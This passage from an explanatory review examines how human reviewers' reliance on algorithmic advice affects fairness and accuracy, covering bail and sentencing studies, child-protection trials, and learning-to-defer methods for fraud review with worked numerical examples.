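The formula also assumes that the reviewers have the same gap when they work alone. An independent reviewer uses her own judgment on most disputed files, so her bias affects the team's gap more than a reliant reviewer's does. If she had a gap of 4 points when working alone and the reliant reviewer had none, their average would still be 2, but the team's gap would rise from 8.5 to 9.3 points. The bank therefore needs to know whether the reviewers who rely least on the model are also the hardest on older applicants.

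### When files are not shared out at random

Suppose 80% of older applicants' files go to the reliant reviewer, perhaps because older people tend to apply at a branch she covers, while younger applicants' files are still split evenly. The team then wrongly declines 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 11% = 17.4% of honest older applicants. The gap between older and younger applicants rises from 8.5 to 10.9 points, although the model and both reviewers behave as before.

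Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky, where a new law in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The recommended default was to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring them to post money, but judges could depart from it by giving a reason. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. However, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its old level within a couple of years. Full adherence to the default would have raised that share by 37 points.

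Judges differed widely. The median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but some released more than 70% and others almost none. In Virginia, where a tool recommended alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk offenders, the strictest judges accepted about 20% of these recommendations and the most lenient almost 70%. These agreement rates partly reflect each judge's own leniency, but they show that a defendant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

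Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined how this affected Black and white male defendants, using 383,080 initial bail decisions by 563 Kentucky judges between 2009 and 2013. After the law, judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level. Differences in charges and criminal records explained little of the change.

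For low-risk defendants, most of the increase in the racial gap disappeared when Albright compared people who faced the same judge in the same month. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents responded more to the new default than those in counties with a larger share of Black residents. A racial gap could therefore open even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. For example, suppose that, among defendants who would otherwise have faced a money requirement, one judge follows the lenient default in 60% of cases and another in 20%. If 80% of the white defendants in this group and 40% of the Black defendants appear before the more responsive judge, the default helps 52% of the white defendants and 36% of the Black defendants.

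For moderate-risk defendants, the gap remained even between people who faced the same judge in the same month. Albright suggests that a judge may make different predictions for Black and white defendants with the same score, which would be selective adherence.

Albright offers two untested explanations for why judges responded differently. Larger counties in Kentucky have a larger share of Black residents and may attract experienced judges who pay less attention to policy suggestions. Judges who have seen more released defendants get into trouble may also be slower to change. Albright measured bail decisions and couldn't observe how many of the defendants who had to post money would have stayed out of trouble, so the study doesn't establish a difference in false positive rates.

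A later paper by the same researcher, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), suggests another reason why reviewers might differ. Kentucky judges could already get the risk levels before June 2011, and used them in an estimated 80% of cases. The main change was the explicit recommendation, which by itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because those who followed it could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. If that is right, a reviewer's follow rate depends partly on how much she fears blame. In a bank, a recommendation to decline offers the same protection, but a mistaken decline is unlikely to be discovered anyway.

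### Designing a model for any mix of reviewers

Measuring every bank analyst's follow rate for every group would take hundreds of cases per person, and the rates might change. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead look for models that cannot make decisions less fair, whichever recommendations people follow.

Most research on fair algorithms checks whether the recommendations would be fair if people followed all of them. Ge and colleagues mainly define fairness as giving people who deserve a favorable decision the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. For the bank, honest older and younger applicants would have the same false positive rate. Uneven reliance on a fair model can still widen the gap between groups, but the risk is smaller with some fair models than with others.

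To see why, suppose applications differ only in the applicant's age. Among honest applicants, the analyst working alone again declines 10% of the older group and 8% of the younger group.

| | Older | Younger | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Lenient model (4% for both), followed for everyone | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Lenient model, followed only for younger applicants | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
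| Stricter model (8% for both), followed for everyone | 8% | 8% | 0 points |
| Stricter model, followed only for younger applicants | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Stricter model, followed only for older applicants | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

Both models are fair if the analyst always follows them. But the lenient one can triple the gap, while the stricter one can never make it larger than the analyst's own. Ge and colleagues call a model like the stricter one compliance-robustly fair, and they prove that a model has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

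1. Its own group gap is no larger than the person's.
2. It is never harsher than the person on any kind of applicant from the group she treats worse.
3. It is never more lenient than the person on any kind of applicant from the group she treats better.

This is because following the model can then only help the group she treats worse and only hurt the group she treats better. The two groups move towards each other, and the limit on the model's own gap stops them from moving too far past each other. The result also holds for someone who follows the model in a random share of cases, or who takes a weighted average of its estimate and her own. It therefore covers a team of reliant and independent reviewers who would make the same judgments alone.

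The drawback in the example is that the stricter model declines 8% of honest applicants, where the lenient one would decline 4%. The stricter model also has to reproduce the analyst's harshness towards younger people, because correcting that harshness might help only them. If the analyst were perfectly fair, the only model that met the conditions would be one that copied her decisions, and the bank would gain nothing from it.

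Ge and colleagues also prove that in some situations no model can be compliance-robustly fair, fair on its own and at least as accurate as the person all at once. They suggest that it may then be better to drop the requirement that the model be fair on its own. In the example, the bank could use a model that declines 6% of honest older applicants and 8% of honest younger ones. The gap in final decisions would still never exceed 2 points, and the bank would turn away fewer honest people than with 8% for both. Some younger applicants might reasonably object that the bank knows how to treat them better and has chosen not to.

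They tested the idea in a simulation with sentencing records from Virginia. They used 15,106 decisions from before the state introduced its risk tool to estimate what each judge would do alone, and 7,327 from 2003 and 2004 to evaluate different models. They also estimated which recommendations each judge would follow. By their estimates, the state's actual tool made nearly every judge less fair and less accurate.

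A model that was fair on its own improved fairness on average, but 14% of the 170 judges became less fair with it and 27% became less accurate. The model with the best predictions made 54% of judges less fair. With the compliance-robust model, only two judges became less fair, both negligibly. With the other models, the judges whose fairness fell most became less fair because they followed unusually lenient recommendations more often for white defendants than for Black ones.

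The simulation assumes that judges would respond to a new model as they had to the old one. The guarantee doesn't require this assumption, but it does require knowing what each person would decide alone. If the estimate of a person's decisions is off by up to 1 percentage point, the final gap could exceed the limit by up to 4 points. In the simulation, each judge also got a model built from their own past decisions. In a bank, the same application could then come with different advice depending on who opened it, which would be hard to explain to an applicant.

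Having every reviewer follow the model might not solve the problem either. An earlier analysis of the same reform, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), estimated that if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool, racial disparities might have grown slightly and young defendants would have fared worse.

### Requiring two reviewers to agree

Another way to protect applicants is to decline an application only if two reviewers separately decide to. With the original numbers, the model wrongly advises declining 20% of honest older applicants. For those applicants, the reliant reviewer declines with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the independent one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. When the model correctly advises accepting, their probabilities of declining are 0.01 and 0.09, respectively.

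If the reviewers' own mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the model's, the chance that two reliant reviewers both wrongly decline an older applicant is

0.2 × 0.91² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 16.6%.

If their final decisions had been unrelated, it would have been 0.19², or 3.6%. The second reviewer adds little because both mostly repeat the model's answer. The same calculation gives 3.5% for a mixed pair and 1.4% for two independent reviewers.

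The last figure depends heavily on the assumption that people's own mistakes are unrelated, but two analysts with the same training may both find the same honest file suspicious. The second column below shows the extreme case, in which they would always give the same answer without the model but still decide independently whether to follow it.

| Honest older applicants wrongly declined | People's own mistakes unrelated | People's own mistakes identical |
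|---|---|---|
| Two reliant reviewers | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| One reliant, one independent | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Two independent reviewers | 1.4% | 8.7% |

If people share the same blind spots, the mixed pair does best. The reliant reviewer mostly repeats the model's mistakes and the independent reviewer mostly makes the mistakes people share, so they rarely agree on a wrong answer. This is the best argument for mixing based on the arithmetic, and it holds only if the model's mistakes differ from people's.

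If reviewers' own mistakes are unrelated, a mixed pair following the rule wrongly declines 3.5% of older applicants and 0.8% of younger ones. The gap falls from 8.5 to 2.7 points, but an older applicant is about four times as likely as a younger one to be wrongly declined, compared with 2.3 times when one reviewer decides each file.

It also lets more fraud through. Suppose the model and each analyst, working alone, would decline 60% of fraudsters, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both reviewers must agree to decline, two reliant reviewers would stop 55% of fraudsters, a mixed pair 38%, and two independent reviewers 36%. Because missed fraud is so expensive, a bank would probably not accept this on every application, but it might for a smaller set where a wrongful decline would do the most harm.

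### Shared errors

The same arithmetic applies when an applicant asks for a second opinion. If a reliant reviewer has wrongly declined an honest older applicant, a second reliant reviewer would also decline her 87% of the time, compared with 19% for an independent reviewer. Her appeal is therefore much more likely to succeed if the second reviewer has a different way of judging.

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision makers on one algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled it in 2021 with employers hiring from the same pool of candidates. They showed that employers can end up with worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm than when each uses its own judgment, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer. Employers who judge separately can find good candidates whom others have overlooked, whereas employers who share a ranking all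 overlook the same people.

A team of reviewers who rely on the same model is a monoculture within one organization. The result about hiring doesn't directly apply, because the bank's analysts aren't competing for applicants. But an honest person the model misjudges faces much the same problem, which would be worse if other banks bought the same model.

But organizations often want their staff to agree. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested ways of making people's judgments more consistent. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. People who saw a machine's advice became more accurate and agreed with each other more than people who only looked at their own estimates again. People who all move towards the right price also move towards each other, so greater agreement alone isn't evidence of shared errors.

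If reviewers were consistent, a decision would no longer depend on whether the reliant or the independent reviewer handled it. But if the bank achieved this by making everyone follow the model, a second opinion would add almost nothing. The apartment experiment instead showed people pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most other people. This also increased accuracy and consistency, without giving anyone a machine's price estimate. However, the pairs were based on the majority's judgments, so the method could spread a bias that most reviewers share.

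### Groups that discuss the advice

The calculation for two reviewers assumes that they don't talk to each other. Members of real committees do, and an independent member might make the others more careful. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 people recruited online predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. After some practice, 93 people judged six defendants alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

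| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

Groups clearly agreed with the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference in their accuracy could easily be chance. If the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong were equally hard, the difference in accuracy between those cases implies a rough follow rate of 16% for individuals and 44% for groups.

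The chat logs contain one possible reason. Some groups started their discussion from the AI's prediction, and members cited it to support their own view. When they couldn't agree, some went with the AI. Using the model as a tiebreaker would undo most of the protection from a mixed pair. If both reviewers had to agree before declining, they would wrongly decline 3.5% of older applicants. If they let the model settle their disagreements, they would wrongly decline 18.6%, almost as many as the reliant reviewer would alone. For two independent reviewers, the rate would rise from 1.4% to 7.5%. A bank that adds a second reviewer to protect applicants therefore has to decide what happens when the two disagree, and accepting the application protects them much more than asking the model.

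The groups' decisions were fairer on one measure, accuracy. Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate (p = 0.028). The gap in false positive rates was 18.8 points for individuals and 12 points for groups, but this difference was not significant. COMPAS had a false positive rate of 44% for Black defendants and 11% for white defendants in these cases. The groups' smaller gap is surprising because they followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, and so should have passed on more of its gap. Each person or group judged only six defendants, so the estimates are noisy.

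Before the experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge. Groups whose members differed more on these measures relied less on the AI, but they were not detectably more accurate or fairer. A diverse committee therefore does not necessarily make fairer decisions because it defers less. The members were strangers in a paid online task, and may have had less reason to keep arguing than colleagues who are responsible for the result.

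### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose the families for which teams could see the score. Workers didn't have to use the score, and each team talked until it reached a unanimous decision. The sample included 4,681 children.

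Teams with the score investigated about as many families as teams without it, but the children were better off. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and hospital visits for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068).

The effects on fairness are less certain. Without the score, girls and Hispanic and low-income children had more of these hospital visits than other children, and Black children seemed to as well. With the score, the differences shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how their statistical software did the calculation. They argue that, based on the estimates, the score is still unlikely to have widened disparities by ethnicity, gender and income.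 Their argument assumes that a policymaker would have considered any effect between −200% and +200% equally likely before seeing the data.

Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with such scores, but with the score the rates were similar. A fairer model could correct a racial gap in people's own decisions in this way, but the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

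The trial also shows a limit of the follow-rate formula, because the model improved people's own judgment without raising their follow rate. Teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so they weren't adopting the model's answer in place of their own. They chose different children at every level of risk, and the children they did not investigate had fewer harmful hospital visits afterwards than those not investigated by teams without the score. Family structure and changes over time appeared more often in the meeting notes when the score was available. The score summarized the family's history, and the workers seem to have spent more of their attention on the new allegation, which the model didn't use.

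Grimon and Mills also estimated that if the county had investigated the same number of children strictly by risk score, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did with or without the score. The estimate doesn't account for legal rules that require or forbid an investigation in some cases, so a real automated system would have worked differently.

Larger teams seemed to reduce disparities more when they had the score, but only on some measures. The researchers detected no difference by team size in how much the score reduced harm to children overall. Most teams had four to six members, and the county didn't assign workers to them at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways, such as which workers were present that day. The trial also had no individuals deciding alone, and the researchers didn't measure how readily each worker followed the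 score. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether larger teams did better because they were more likely to include an independent member, because they had more information, or by chance.

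## How can cases be shared out between reliant and independent reviewers?

When the bank gives each analyst a random half of the applications, it ignores that they make different mistakes. In the two-analyst example, the reliant reviewer is harsher than the independent reviewer on honest older applicants and more lenient towards younger ones. Suppose a fifth of the files come from older applicants. The bank could give all of them to the independent reviewer and fill the rest of her half with younger applicants' files. The table shows the share of honest applicants the team would wrongly decline.

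| | Older | Younger | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files shared at random | 15% | 6.5% | 8.5 points |
| All older applicants' files to the independent reviewer | 11% | 6.2% | 4.8 points |
| All older applicants' files to the reliant reviewer | 19% | 6.8% | 12.2 points |

Sending the older applicants' files to the independent reviewer helps both groups. It also lets through no more fraud if the model and both analysts would each decline 60% of fraudsters, as in the earlier example. In practice, the law might not let a bank sort files by age, and the bank wouldn't know these rates. Learning to defer aims for a similar benefit by training a system to use all the facts in each file to decide whether the model or a person should handle the case, and which person.

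### Learning to defer

An older method, rejection learning, passes a case to a person whenever the model is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel objected in 2018 that this ignores whether the person would do any better, and proposed learning to defer instead. In 2024, Alves and colleagues built a three-part version for teams of reviewers, called DeCCaF.

1. A classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. If the estimate is 20% and the system accepts the application, it has an 80% chance of being right.
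2. A model of the reviewers estimates the chance that each of them would decide this application correctly. It learns from past decisions, using the facts of the application, the identity of the reviewer and, if reviewers see one, the fraud score.
3. An assigner divides up a batch of files, such as a day's work, to make the expected number of correct decisions as high as possible without exceeding anyone's workload.

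Reliance matters in the second part. If a reviewer tends to decline honest applicants when the score is high, the reviewer model can learn to predict those mistakes without anyone measuring her follow rate. The assigner can then send such files to someone else.

When each reviewer can take only a limited number of files, giving each file to the person most likely to get it right may not produce the most correct decisions overall. Suppose the reliant reviewer has a 90% chance of being right on file A and 80% on file B, the independent reviewer has 85% and 50%, and each has time for one file. If the bank starts by giving file A to the reliant reviewer, the independent reviewer gets file B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Swapping the files raises it to 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65. With thousands of files, the best division is hard to find, so Alves and colleagues use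 a general-purpose solver and stop it after a time limit.

Earlier methods for teams generally needed every reviewer's decision on every training case. DeCCaF needs only one decision per case, which is what a bank normally has. But it also needs data on which decisions were right, so selective labeling is a problem here too.

Another difficulty is that, once the system was running, the bank would see how each reviewer did only on the files the system had picked for her. Alves and colleagues, by contrast, trained DeCCaF on files assigned to reviewers at random. *Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that learning to defer had no way to learn from partial data that isn't a random sample. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some random files from time to time. This would also make staff appraisals fairer, because the system might send the hardest files to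 the best reviewer and make her look worse than she is.

*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil) studies deliberate attacks on learning-to-defer systems and defenses against them. This seems relevant to fraud, since a fraudster who worked out which applications go to the most lenient reviewer could write one that would be sent to that reviewer.

### How to simulate a fraud analyst

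No public dataset records the decisions of real fraud analysts, so Alves and colleagues simulate them. Their formula starts from the right answer for each application and replaces it with the wrong one with some probability. For an honest application,

P(wrongly declined) = σ(β₀ − αS),

and for a fraudulent one,

P(wrongly accepted) = σ(β₁ + αS),

where

S = (w·x + w_M M) ÷ √(w·w + w_M²).

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The base levels β₀ and β₁ set how often the analyst makes each kind of mistake, and the strength α sets how much her mistakes vary from case to case. x holds the facts of the application, and w holds the weight she gives each one. M is the fraud score, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the threshold for flagging an application. Its weight, w_M, is negative for an analyst who becomes harsher as the score rises. Because of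 the division, only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

If an analyst is swayed only by the score, every weight in w is zero and S = −M. With a strength of 4 and both base levels at −1, her chance of wrongly declining an honest applicant at the highest score is σ(−1 + 4 × 0.5) = σ(1), or 73%. The table compares her with an analyst whose strength is 0 and whose chance of error is therefore the same for every case.

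| | Lowest score | At the threshold | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by the score: declines an honest applicant | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| Swayed by the score: accepts a fraudster | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Not swayed: makes either mistake | 27% | 27% | 27% |

If the first analyst gave the other facts in the file as much total weight as the score, the score would influence her less. When those facts were neutral, her chance of declining an honest applicant would range from 8% to 60% instead of from 5% to 73%.

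This simulated analyst relies on the model less than she appears to. Someone who considered only the score would treat an honest and a fraudulent application with the same score identically. But among applications scored at the threshold, she declines 27% of the honest ones and 73% of the fraudulent ones, because the formula for her decisions starts from whether the application is actually fraudulent. She is more like a fairly skilled analyst whose mistakes tend to match the model's than like the reliant reviewer in the two-analyst example, who copies the model's answer nine times out of ten.

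### Fifty simulated analysts

The FiFAR dataset, published by Alves and colleagues in 2023, contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts of four kinds. Standard analysts depend on the model's score and about 12 other facts, and are on average as unfair to older applicants as the model is. Model-agreeing analysts rely more heavily on the score than standard analysts do, sparse analysts use fewer facts, and "unfair" analysts are more likely to wrongly decline older applicants. All four kinds have similar overall error rates. A version of the work appeared in *Scientific Data* in April 2025 as *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, but the figures below are from 2023.

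In one test, the system took applications in batches of 250. It declined the 5% with the highest scores, randomly assigned the next 50 to analysts, and accepted the rest. The loss is the sum of the mistakes, with a wrongly declined applicant weighted about a twentieth as much as a missed fraud.

| Who reviewed the files | Loss | Predictive equality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (model alone) | 918 | 0.33 |
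| Model-agreeing analysts | 813 | 0.37 |
| Sparse analysts | 766 | 0.29 |
| Standard analysts | 742 | 0.30 |
| "Unfair" analysts | 736 | 0.22 |

The more reliant analysts did worse than the standard ones on cost, but treated older and younger applicants slightly more equally. This may be because the system had already declined the highest scorers, so the model would probably have accepted most of the files that reached the analysts. Under the formula, if an application scores 2%, below the 5.1% threshold, an analyst swayed only by the score has a 10% chance of declining it if it is honest and a 55% chance of accepting it if it is fraudulent. Both figures are 27% for an analyst who isn't swayed. Reliant analysts therefore turn away fewer honest people of any age but miss more fraud, which costs far more than turning away honest people.

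By the team-gap formula, following the model more often narrows the gap only if people's own gap is larger than the model's. Here the researchers decided how unfair the people were, so their result doesn't show that reliance makes teams fairer in general. If they had made the standard analysts fairer than the model, the model-agreeing group might well have been the more unequal one. Alves and colleagues also warn that their method could exaggerate bias, because an analyst who gives a lot of weight to a fact correlated with age will be harsher on older people.

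The "unfair" analysts had the lowest loss, but the gap between them and the standard analysts was well within the variation between runs. Their ratio of 0.22 means the system declined honest people in the worse-treated age group more than four times as often as those in the other group. The loss doesn't reflect this disparity because it counts every wrongful decline equally, whatever the person's age group.

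Alves and colleagues also tried to improve on random sharing by predicting each analyst's mistakes and choosing the division of files with the lowest predicted loss. With the "unfair" analysts, this method reduced the loss from 736 to 714 and raised the ratio from 0.22 to 0.25. With the model-agreeing analysts, it made almost no difference (810 against 813), but it reduced the loss from 815 to 783 when analysts handled half of all files. With the standard analysts, it increased the loss from 742 to 788. Alves and colleagues suggest that analysts with one dominant habit are easier to predict. If so, a bank might find it easier to share out files well among reviewers who lean heavily on the score than among those who weigh many things.

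### Sharing files by predicted mistakes

DeCCaF did better when Alves and colleagues tested it on flagged applications. They used teams of nine simulated analysts and a classifier, and each member had to decide about a tenth of the applications. They combined two alert rates with three ratios for weighting the two kinds of mistake, and repeated each of the six scenarios 25 times. The system learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

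DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with a rival learning-to-defer method, because its published average cost is about 9% below that method's and 13% below that of random sharing. In the scenario most like the bank's, these were the costs per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1:

| Who decides | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| The bank declines every alert | 4.79 |
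| The classifier decides every alert | 4.58 |
| Files shared at random | 4.00 |
| Rival learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

Sharing cases at random among the analysts and the classifier was already much better than using the classifier alone, and DeCCaF added a further 15%. But the gain varied by scenario. In the two scenarios where wrongful declines had the lowest cost, the reviewer model was no better than chance at predicting which decisions would be right. In one of these, DeCCaF was no better than random sharing (0.79 against 0.80). In the other, it still had lower costs, perhaps because it could identify which files to leave to the classifier.

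Alves and colleagues didn't study fairness here, though they gave every simulated analyst some tendency to be harsher on older applicants. They plan to add fairness incentives later. Until someone tests this, there is little reason to expect such a system to protect honest older applicants, because it minimizes cost and turning one of them away costs little. It could produce either of the uneven arrangements in the table at the start of this section, depending on which one let through less fraud.

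### Dependence without an effect on performance

Alves and colleagues define dependence by the model's effect on a person's performance, but they set an analyst's performance separately from her dependence. In the 2024 paper, they first draw the weights, including the weight on the score. They then draw a target for how costly the analyst's mistakes should be, usually close to the classifier's own cost, and solve for the base levels that hit it. They use the same nine sets of weights in all six scenarios while changing the targets. The target therefore sets the overall cost of an analyst's mistakes, and her dependence on the score determines which cases she gets wrong.

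Suppose that half of the honest applicants have the highest possible score and half the lowest. The analyst swayed by the score wrongly declines 73% of the high scorers and 5% of the low scorers, or 39% overall. If her target false positive rate is 27%, the method lowers her base level from −1 to about −1.9. She then declines 52% of the high scorers and 2% of the low scorers. Her overall false positive rate now matches that of the analyst who ignores the score, so a bank that looked only at overall performance couldn't tell the two analysts apart.

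The method also doesn't specify how the same analyst would perform without the score, which is needed to measure the model's effect on her. Setting performance and dependence separately is still useful for testing assigners, because researchers can change where the mistakes fall without changing how costly they are. But the FiFAR results can't show what happens when real analysts start seeing a score or come to rely on it more.

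### Keeping the two judgments apart

The bank could hide the model's answer from its analysts, rather than working out who follows the model and sharing files accordingly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. This goes further than asking analysts for a first answer before showing them the advice, because nobody has the chance to defer.

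The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten existing datasets used to compare them, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The overall gain was 4.45 percentage points. But the procedure needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The AI was right on 77% of the cases. When people saw advice that contradicted their own answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The second person, who hadn't seen the advice, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. The procedure therefore behaves like a single reviewer who follows the AI at those higher rates. It isn't much better at telling right advice from wrong, but it follows the AI far more often, which helps when the AI is usually right.

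This suggests that the procedure would help less in a team that already defers a lot. On the 100 old applications, the analyst and the model agreed on 65 right answers and disputed 30. If the second person settled disputes as well as the second people in Berger and colleagues' data, she would get about 19 of the 30 right, for a total of 84, compared with 82 for the analyst with advice and 85 for the model. If she were right on three-quarters of the disputes, the total would be 87 or 88, though disputed cases are often hard for everyone.

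How well the procedure works depends heavily on who breaks ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people in the weakest third gained 8 points more from the procedure than from advice, and those in the strongest third 1.9 points more. But when someone from the weakest third broke ties, the procedure was worse than advice at every skill level. Berger and colleagues recommend using the best people as tie-breakers, which also limits how many cases those people have to see.

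Berger and colleagues compared accuracy rather than the gap between groups, but we can estimate the gap for the two-analyst example. The outcome is the same as a majority vote between the model and two people. If all their mistakes are unrelated, the vote wrongly declines 4.6% of honest older applicants and 1.4% of younger ones, and stops 65% of fraudsters rather than 60%. If the two people always make the same mistakes, their shared answer always decides the outcome, and the wrongful decline rates are 10% and 8%, as for either person alone. The gap is then 2 percentage points instead of 3.2, but both groups are worse off.

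If the bank sends its analysts only flagged applications, the model's vote is always "decline", so an application gets through only if both analysts accept it. An honest older applicant whom the model has flagged would have a 19% chance of being declined (1 − 0.9²), compared with 10% if one analyst who ignored the score decided alone. This is the reverse of the rule that two reviewers must agree before the bank declines anyone. The analysts would also know before opening each file that the model had flagged it, so the bank would have to mix in unflagged applications to keep their judgments independent.

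Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining decisions that people had already made alone, so the "second person" didn't know she was breaking a tie. In an office she would know that a colleague and the model disagreed, and she might guess which answer came from the model.

### Advice tailored to the reviewer

The bank could also keep showing advice but choose which advice each reviewer sees. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) developed a method that does this after the reviewer has given a first answer. It estimates how likely she is to accept advice that contradicts her, given her confidence and the AI's, and withholds advice whose expected benefit doesn't justify the time and effort she would spend on the disagreement.

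A simplified version shows how this treats different reviewers. When a reviewer accepts contradictory advice, she removes a mistake if the advice is right and adds one if it is wrong. If the advice has a chance q of being right, each acceptance saves q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 mistakes on average. Showing it is therefore worthwhile if

P(she accepts) × (2q − 1) > cost of a disagreement.

Suppose that ten disagreements are as bad as one mistake, so the method shows advice only if its expected benefit is above 0.1. If the advice is 80% likely to be right, its expected benefit is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54 for a reliant reviewer, who accepts 90% of advice that contradicts their own judgement, and 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 for an independent one, who accepts 10%. The method therefore shows it only to the reliant reviewer. If the advice is 55% likely to be right, the benefit for the reliant reviewer falls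 to 0.09, and the method shows it to neither.

The method would protect reliant reviewers from unreliable advice and rarely advise independent ones. That saves time but leaves any bias of the independent reviewer uncorrected. Since she would rarely see the model's answer, the two reviewers' decisions could also differ more than if both saw it in every case. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, found that advising on every case was best only when people used advice perfectly and disagreements were no burden to them.

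Wolczynski and colleagues also vary the advice itself between reviewers, training the AI to be useful where a particular person is weak, even if that makes it less accurate overall. They tested this in simulations based on data about heart disease, loans and staff departures. In one heart disease test, the simulated expert was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI 78%. Advice from the ordinary AI on every case made the expert's decisions worse, even when disagreements carried no penalty. The tailored advice either helped or did no harm.

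One simulated expert diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, and was 97.5% confident about everyone. His overall accuracy was still 87.5% because women made up only about a twelfth of the patients. Tailored advice corrected more of his decisions than ordinary advice did, while contradicting him less often, because it was given mainly when it was both accurate and confident enough to persuade him. This looks promising for a biased reviewer, but the researchers wrote the rule for how simulated people respond to confidence, based on earlier experiments. A real doctor who was 97.5% sure might ignore the advice.

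### What a bank would have to record

The three arrangements need different information about real reviewers.

| Arrangement | Data on reviewers |
|---|---|
| Learning to defer | Each reviewer's past decisions on files with known outcomes, the score she saw, and a continuing supply of randomly assigned files |
| Separate judgments | None for training, but a sample of unaided decisions with known outcomes to choose tie-breakers and check that the procedure helps |
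| Tailored advice | Each reviewer's unaided decision, her stated confidence and whether she accepted contradictory advice, on files with known outcomes |

Tailored advice requires the most work from reviewers, who would have to practice with an AI on old cases before the bank could build the system. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend this kind of risk-free trial anyway. The bank could also use the results to measure how often each reviewer follows right and wrong advice.

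Little public data of this kind exists. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two real datasets suitable for assigning cases among several people. One has 22 experts' readings of 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other has 170 online workers' labels for 1,471 tweets, about 87 per worker. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) has since added the Collab-CXR readings. But even a radiologist who read all 324 of its cases would provide far fewer decisions than the 2,900 per analyst that DeCCaF learned from.

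*HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates users in healthcare, cybersecurity and connected devices, and records whether each one accepts or overrides the AI and why. This is closer to what researchers need to study reliance than FiFAR, which records only the final decision. But the simulated users still behave as their designer specified, so a bank that wanted to know how its own analysts respond to a fraud score would have to test the analysts themselves.
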